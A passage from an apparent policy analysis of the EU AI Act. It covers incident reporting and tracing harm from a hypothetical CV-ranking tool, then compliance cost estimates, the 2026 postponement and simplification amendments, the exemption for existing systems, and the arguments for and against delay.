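The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Buscemi and colleagues note that draft Commission guidance proposes a common template for these reports.

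These rules work best for events that people notice, such as a medical device injuring a patient. Unlawful discrimination by the CV tool would also count as a serious incident, but it is much less clear when the company becomes aware of it. A low impact ratio with a wide confidence interval is a reason to investigate, but a company could argue it is not yet an incident. The company could avoid reporting by never collecting enough data to be sure. The Commission's guidance could prevent this by specifying what result requires an investigation and how soon the company must complete it.

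### Tracing a harm to the system

Even when the authority knows that someone has lost out, it may struggle to show that the tool was the cause. The payroll applicant's low rank could come from the language model, the company's instructions to it or a badly worded job description. The council also contributed to the outcome by having recruiters read so few CVs.

Rerunning the ranking without her career gap, as the company could do to explain the result, would help to separate these causes. But the authority would need her CV, the other applicants' CVs and the exact version of the tool. Data protection law requires the council to delete applicants' data when it no longer needs them, and the maker of the language model may have withdrawn the old version.

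Overall statistics cannot fill this gap for an individual. If the authority knew that the tool had wrongly rejected 60 of 400 applicants with long career gaps, it could order the company to fix the tool. But the authority still could not tell which 60 applicants had been wrongly rejected, and a woman claiming compensation would have to show that she was probably one of them.

The company could preserve much of the evidence by running the comparison before the council deletes the CVs. After each ranking, the software could remove career gaps from the CVs that have them, rank those applicants again and log any large changes. This would require more computing and would cover only the characteristics the company had thought to test. But the log would need only two ranks and a version number for each applicant, so the council could delete the CVs on time without destroying the best evidence of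 what the tool had done.

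## Costs, postponement and the dispute over simplification

The company selling the CV tool must pay for its tests, technical file and monitoring plan however many councils buy it. Estimates of the cost run from about €10,000 to €400,000. Some cover only the work on a single system, while others include the quality management system, which a company sets up once for all its high-risk products. All are forecasts, and the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) acknowledges that there were no reliable calculations because most of the Act did not yet apply.

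### The cost of one system

The Commission's first estimate of compliance costs came from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. According to DataGuidance, they put the cost at about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or 17% of the investment in it, which implies an investment of around €175,000. CEPS, the think tank that led the study, explains in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the full 17% applies only to a company that isn't already doing any of the required work.

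The European Commission's own 2021 estimates are lower, at €6,000 to €7,000 per application to meet the requirements, €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance, and €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the time users spend on human oversight. The council, as the user, would pay the yearly amount. The 2025 working document gives a maximum of around €10,000, plus the cost of verification, for a company that follows standard business procedures.

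Most of the gap between €10,000 and €30,000 therefore depends on how much of the required work a company already does. Costs will be nearer €10,000 for a vendor that routinely tests its software and keeps good records, and nearer €30,000 for two engineers with a prototype.

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, October 2026) attributes a cost range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system to the Commission but names no source document. The range is well above the €13,000 to €17,500 that the Commission's figures add up to. It also supposedly applies to systems already under product-safety and quality-management rules, which would exclude most recruitment tools. The range is therefore a poor basis for the company's budget.

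### Why the fixed cost weighs more on small firms

Renda and colleagues also estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, according to CEPS. The Commission left this cost out of its impact assessment. Commission staff argued that including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already have such a system, as ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices, but a start-up that writes recruitment software may well not have one.

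The €400,000 figure comes from Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. CEPS suspects that he added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance. That calculation charges the cost of the whole system to one product, although later products would share it.

Suppose a small company has a turnover of €2 million and one high-risk system, and a large company has a turnover of €100 million and ten such systems. Both start without a quality management system, pay the lowest set-up cost and spread it over five years.

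| Yearly cost | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up quality management | €38,600 | €38,600 |
| Maintaining it | €71,400 | €71,400 |
| Work on each system, at €30,000 | €30,000 | €300,000 |
| Total | €140,000 | €410,000 |
| Total per system | €140,000 | €41,000 |
| Share of turnover | 7% | 0.4% |

At a profit margin of 10%, compliance would take 70% of the small company's profit and about 4% of the large one's. The table exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a large company's quality management system would probably cost more to run, though a large company is also more likely to have one already.

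Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, made a similar calculation for a firm with a turnover of €10 million and a 10% margin. He deducted the €400,000 cost of a quality management system from a single year's profit, which reduced it by 40%. If the cost is spread over five years, the system would take 11% to 14% of profit each year, which is still a serious burden.

Later industry figures are higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 German AI Association study that gives annual operating costs of €300,000, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. Providers of recruitment tools assess their own products, so they can avoid much of the certification cost unless customers insist on a certificate.

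The number of customers matters as much as the size of the company. If the small company sold its tool to ten councils with 20,000 applications each, €140,000 would come to 70 cents per application. With only one council, it would be €7, and the product might not survive.

### Estimates for the whole economy

According to CEPS, Mueller appears to have calculated the €31 billion cost over five years by applying the 17% figure to all expected investment in AI. Renda and colleagues assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, which alone would cut the total to about €3.1 billion. Subtracting the cost of work that companies already do would reduce it further. The share of high-risk systems may be above 10%, but the Act does not impose these costs on all AI.

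The Commission's estimate of what postponement would save is also fragile. It started from €200 million to €600 million a year for compliance and verification, and assumed that a lack of standards would raise this by 34%, or €68 million to €204 million. The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early. A fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13.33% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 26.67% expected 20% to 50%. Taking 80% for the top group and the midpoint for the others reproduces the Commission's figure:

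0.20 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 ≈ 34

The remaining 40% gave no figure, so the Commission apparently counted them as expecting no increase. Without them, the average would be about 57% and the saving would be €113 million to €340 million. The survey had 44 responses, but the percentages suggest that only 15 or 30 people answered this question.

The Commission expected its whole package for the AI Act to save €297 million to €433 million a year. More than half of this, €222.75 million, came from dropping companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, at an assumed €1,000 per company. That duty applies to AI of every risk level, so most of the expected saving had little to do with high-risk systems. For another item in the estimate, the Commission calculated that 1,250 mid-sized companies would benefit from simpler documentation, but its stated percentages give about 520.

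### From conditional dates to fixed ones

Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the high-risk duties would have applied once standards, common specifications or guidelines were available, or on a final date if they never were. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) puts the maximum delay at 16 months and warns that the uncertain timing could add complexity.

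The German AI Association, KIBV (2026), welcomed the conditional start, under which no company would have had to comply before it knew how. But the company selling the CV tool could not have told its customers or investors when the duties would begin, and the Commission would have had a say in its own deadline. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
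| 19 November 2025 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its amendments |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators agree on fixed dates |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the agreed text |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council, which represents the member states, approves it |
| 24 July 2026 | The Official Journal publishes the regulation, dated 8 July |
| 27 July 2026 | The regulation enters into force |

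The law took effect six days before the original deadline of 2 August. Companies that expected politicians to finish in time were right, but cautious companies had to keep preparing for the old date until late July.

Negotiators had hoped to agree in April but disagreed about products under Annex I (Mondaq, 2026). Makers of products in Section A of that annex, such as medical devices, must follow both the AI Act and their own sector's law. Products in Section B face AI requirements only through their sector's law, once the EU has updated it. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, wanted to move all Section A products into Section B and said, "We are not asking for deregulation". Parliament supported the move in March.

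The final text moves only machinery out of Section A. MedTech Europe, which represents medical device makers, regrets that the Council's preference for parallel requirements prevailed. However, the Commission must adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that limit duties under the AI Act where a Section A law already gives equal protection.

### What else the amendment changed

Apart from the changes on sensitive data and registration, the Official Journal of the European Union text makes several that affect costs or enforcement:

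- All small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified quality management system, previously an option only for the smallest.
- Companies slightly above that size get simplified documentation and lower maximum fines.
- A component used only for convenience or efficiency is not a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
- Employers must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.
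- Authorities can fine companies that fail to make the required agreements with suppliers or to help a new provider.
- The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the underlying model.
- From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems for making sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material.

Simplified quality management is meant to reduce the cost that burdens small firms most. How much they save depends on how much work authorities let them skip, because the amendment still requires the same level of protection. If simplification cut the fixed cost in the earlier example by a quarter, the small company would still pay €82,500 a year for quality management.

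The CV tool stays under national supervision because its provider and the maker of its language model are separate companies.

### Systems already on the market

The most lasting effect of the delay may come from the exemption for existing systems. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on the market, and it also covers later units of the same design.

If the company sells its first copy to a private employer on 1 December 2027, it could still sell the same version to other private employers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties. A rival that launched two days later would have to comply from its first sale. The 2024 Act already had this kind of exemption, along with the 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities. The postponement extended the exemption to systems released in the additional 16 months.

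There is a reasonable case for protecting existing products, since a manufacturer cannot easily redesign a machine it sold years ago, but it is weaker for software that a company updates every month. The rule also gives providers a reason to leave faults unfixed. If the company redesigned its tool to stop penalising career gaps, it might lose the exemption. However, the makers of language models withdraw old versions, so few tools like this one are likely to stay unchanged for long.

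### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado also postponed its AI Act, from February to June 2026. Lawmakers took up the act again in 2026, so employers should check the current statute instead of relying on summaries of the original. A postponement gives opponents time to change the rules themselves, and a company that prepares early may prepare for requirements that later change. The EU's delay also came with changes to the substance of the rules.

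South Korea instead brought its AI Basic Act into force in January 2026, with a grace period for fines. Companies have to start complying, and regulators can see where they struggle before punishing anyone. A company that expects no fine may do very little, but the duty exists and customers can ask about it. In the EU, the council's applicants cannot yet rely on the high-risk duties.

### The case for more time

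Industry's best argument is that a company cannot sensibly build to a requirement nobody has specified. A company that designs its own tests pays twice if the eventual standard differs. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) blames missing standards and guidance for the problem, and the industry group EAIF (2025) asked for an extra 12 to 24 months. EAIF also suggested giving companies early access to nearly final standards, with a warning that they might change. Early access would especially help small firms, because large ones can send staff to the drafting committees.

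In one of the Commission's consultations, 77.5% of companies developing AI named the timetable for the high-risk rules as their main difficulty. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their supervisors and reported shortages of money and experts, whom private companies also want to hire. Without supervisors, honest companies would pay for compliance while others ignored the law at little risk.

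### The case against delay

Consumer groups and other NGOs, some standards bodies and members of the public told the Commission that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. A company that set up its quality management system for August 2026 will have spent about €95,000 maintaining it during the 16-month delay, based on the study's figure of €71,400 a year. A competitor that did nothing saves that money and can charge less, so both companies may wait before the next deadline to see whether it moves.

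The main objection to the proposed simplification concerns its effect on the people the Act is meant to protect. I-Com (2026) reports that many feared an excessive impact on fundamental rights, although others found the simplification too modest. The Commission accepts that postponement could delay the benefits for these rights, but considers this proportionate because applying the rules on time might have been unworkable or extremely costly.

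The Commission estimated the savings in money but did not put a price on the lost protection. Suppose the CV tool had gone on sale just after the original deadline, and that compliance would have halved the 100 wrongful rejections a year at each council. Over 16 months, the delay would lead to about 67 additional wrongful rejections at one council, or 670 at ten. The halving is a guess, but many of the assumptions behind the savings are also guesses.

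### Whether the delay addresses its causes

The amendment attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to delays in setting up national authorities. The extra time will help with standards only if the drafters use it, because the duties start on a fixed date even if the standards are late again. Even on the current timetable, the company may have only a few months to apply the standards it needs. The amendment tells the Commission to have support ready "in due time", but gives it until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans, only three months before the rules apply to recruitment tools.

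Standards would solve only some of the problems that companies reported. In the survey of early adopters, 75% complained of ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance, and 52.5% of delayed standards. In another consultation, 30% of small and medium-sized firms had difficulty working out the Act's scope and which rules applied, while 18% had difficulty getting access to standards and other compliance tools. Final guidelines on classification might help these firms more than another technical standard.

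The delay alone does not give authorities more inspectors either. Moving supervision of some systems to the AI Office should help, because the Commission estimates that it would take 55 staff at EU level, compared with at least 117 across the member states. This move does not directly benefit recruitment tools built on another company's model. The amendment helps product makers more, because it simplifies the procedure for authorising the bodies that assess their products. Existing bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply, about six months before the product rules start.

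The delay is therefore easiest to defend for duties that depend on unfinished technical methods, such as testing robustness. But it also covers duties that need no technical standard, such as the council's duty to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, a notice it could write in an afternoon. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for notices and suspended fines for honest mistakes, as South Korea did for its law.
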